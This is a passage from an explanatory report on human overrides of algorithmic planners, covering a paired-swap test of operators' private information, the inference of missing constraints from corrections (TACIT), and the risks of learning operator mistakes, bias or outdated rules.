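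3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000.
6. Work out how often the shuffled predictions had no more errors than the real ones, deciding ties at random.

A low share in the last step means that the operators would rarely have done so well by chance. If an operator correctly predicts a blocked road in one case and a clear road in its twin, a swap creates two errors. A swap has no effect if the two predictions or the two outcomes are the same.

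Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or, if sent home, return to the hospital within that time. The algorithm was a standard risk score calculated from nine facts about the patient.

The physicians were right 55% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these outcomes. The physicians caught 99% of the serious cases, and the rule caught 98%.

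The test nevertheless gave evidence that the physicians used information beyond the recorded data. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. If the physicians had used only the recorded data, these 44 pairs should have split about evenly. They may, for example, have asked patients whether they took blood thinners, which the score doesn't include.

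People can therefore have valuable information and still make worse decisions than a formula, because they use the other data less well. If operators pass the test, designers should look for the information the planner lacks and find a way to enter it. Passing the test alone does not justify giving operators more freedom to override.

The test is harder to apply to overrides themselves, because an override can change the outcome. If the operator keeps A off a road, reviewers can't tell from A's journey whether the road was blocked. Alur and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach. In the hospitals, this was less of a problem because a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. For a vehicle team, reviewers can choose an outcome that the override doesn't affect, such as the state of the road,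 or ask operators for predictions about the plans they approve as well as those they override.

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) applies the test to the actions of college advisors and warns that a positive result does not show that an advisor's action improved a student's later grades. A confounding factor may also link the two, so the study recommends looking for other evidence that advisors used information the algorithm lacked, such as accounts of how they made their decisions.

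Pairing is also difficult when the planner uses many inputs, since few cases will match on all of them. Reviewers can instead pair cases by the algorithm's prediction, such as the expected chance of success. But operators might then pass the test by making better use of data the planner already has.

### From repeated overrides to a missing constraint

A single override rarely shows which constraint is missing. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) give an example in *TACIT* of a factory that makes $x$ motors and $y$ machines. Its planning program maximizes $2x + 5y$ subject to $2x + 3y \le 10$ and $x + y \le 4$. The designers forgot that every machine needs a motor, so the program proposes three machines and no motors. The user changes this to two of each.

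The missing rule, $x \ge y$, explains the correction, but so would a limit of two machines, or changing the values of a motor and a machine from 2 and 5 to 3 and 4. Suppose the two limits later rise to 15 and 6, and the user asks for three motors and three machines. That correction rules out the two-machine limit, which would have led to four motors and two machines, but the changed values still fit both corrections.

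Plans the operator approved can be as useful to review as overrides. The table compares three possible rules with an operator's decisions in the earthquake scenario. Robots A and D are heavy ground robots, and G is a light one.

| Operator's decision | A is unfit for deliveries | No ground robots in the building | No heavy robots in the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A off a delivery in the building | Fits | Fits | Fits |
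| Takes D off a delivery in the building | Not explained | Fits | Fits |
| Approves G for a delivery in the building | Fits | Contradicted | Fits |
| Approves A for a delivery elsewhere | Contradicted | Fits | Fits |

A reviewer cannot tell from the overrides alone which of the last two rules is correct. Only the approval of G shows that the operator objects to weight rather than to ground robots in general, and only if the operator looked at the plan before approving it. The reason in the override record could have settled this after the first order.

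A reviewer can also ask the operator about cases that differ in one respect. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that correcting a robot's motion changes many features at once, so the reason for the correction is unclear. In their method, a person moves objects in the scene while the robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved objects can explain the edit. A station could similarly replay a delivery with only the robot's weight changed and ask the operator if they would still object.

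Bouscary and colleagues' system, TACIT, searches for missing rules automatically. In one approach, an optimization program looks for an inequality that excludes the rejected plans but allows the corrected ones, and a language model then turns that inequality into a meaningful rule, for instance by rounding $0.98x_i + 1.03x_j - 1.01y_k \le 0.97$ to $x_i + x_j - y_k \le 1$. In the other approach, the language model proposes the form of a rule and the optimization program fills in the numbers.

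The researchers tested TACIT on 38 faulty models, with 128 training cases for each. A repair counted as successful only if its plans were within 1% of the best possible result on all 256 new cases. With the strongest language model, at least one of five attempts succeeded for 78.9% of the faulty models, compared with 60.5% when the language model worked without the optimization steps. A single attempt succeeded 64.2% of the time on average, which is a better guide for someone who runs the system once. The corrections came from known correct models, whereas real operators are less consistent and may have reasons that the data don't include.

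Abdellaoui and colleagues do not try to state the rule. They train software to predict, for each truck and trip, a value $\hat{x}$ between 0 and 1 for how likely the human planners are to keep that trip. The routing program then minimizes

$$\text{routing cost} + \lambda \sum |x - \hat{x}|,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the plan includes the trip and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the learned habits. With a large enough $\lambda$, the plans obeyed all five rules in every test week. In the best version, they cost at most 1.64% more than plans made with full knowledge of the rules. These results come from the artificial plans, so they do not show how well the method would separate rules from disruptions in real ones.

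Some of the learned rules would fit CBBA better than others. A rule that certain trucks cannot visit a particular block of forest can go into the compatibility matrix. Unmodified CBBA cannot enforce a rule that the fleet may serve only one of two groups of mills in the morning, because that rule links the work of several vehicles.

### Building predicted overrides into the plan

Designers can also predict where people will depart from a plan and change the plan in advance. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of this in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Workers there received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use for each order and how to pack it. They departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time.

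Sun and colleagues distinguish two causes of deviations from an algorithm's instructions. In information deviations, workers know something the algorithm doesn't and find a better solution. In complexity deviations, they are unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly, for instance because the items they are packing fit into the box in only one awkward arrangement.

The researchers trained a program to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and a new algorithm adjusted the instructions for those packages. They then randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

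The researchers randomized the orders, so easier packages in one group are unlikely to explain the difference. The time saved is better evidence of success than the drop in deviations, because a planner could reduce overrides by copying operators' mistakes.

The result applies most directly to plans that are hard to carry out. If operators often swap two drones because their routes cross and are difficult to follow on the map, designers could have the planner avoid crossing routes. But if operators swap them because one has a faulty camera, designers would need to include the fault in the planner's data.

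### When errors and temporary conditions become rules

A program that learns from overrides can also learn an operator's mistake. Suppose an operator wrongly believes that drone C has a weak battery and takes it off ten long flights. The log then contains ten consistent overrides, all based on one false belief. TACIT's method assumes that a correction is better than the plan it replaces. Bouscary and colleagues also assumed that corrections are optimal. When they relaxed this second assumption and allowed corrections up to 5% worse than the best plan, successful repairs fell by only 4.8 percentage points. That test did not include corrections based on a consistent false belief.

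Overrides can also reflect prejudice. *Man and machine* describes a study of sentencing in which race, age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would depart from algorithmic advice. Software trained on those decisions could repeat the same bias in its recommendations. Reviewers should therefore check which facts predict an override, and whether several operators made the same change independently.

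Temporary conditions are harder to spot because the operator was right at the time. If the log shows five detours around the fallen power line, a program may treat the road as permanently closed. Priorities also change. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used past production plans at the chemical company Dow to infer how much planners cared about each goal. Avoiding shortages and keeping production cycles regular mattered most, but the model predicted plans more accurately when the weights given to the goals could vary over time. The researchers then discussed the results with an expert planner, who could confirm whether they matched actual practice.

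An outdated rule can also stop the team from collecting evidence against it. Once the planner bars heavy robots from a building, it no longer proposes them there, so operators never get a chance to approve one. Abdellaoui and colleagues' design retrains the software every week on recent plans. This helps it keep up with new habits, but plans that follow an old rule could reinforce that rule.

Designers can limit these risks by storing each learned rule separately from the score, along with the overrides it was learned from and a review date. Before the rule takes effect, they can test it on missions that the software did not learn from and have someone check the underlying fact, such as the state of C's battery. If nobody has confirmed the rule by its review date, what happens to it should depend on the reason for the rule, as with the expiry time of an order.
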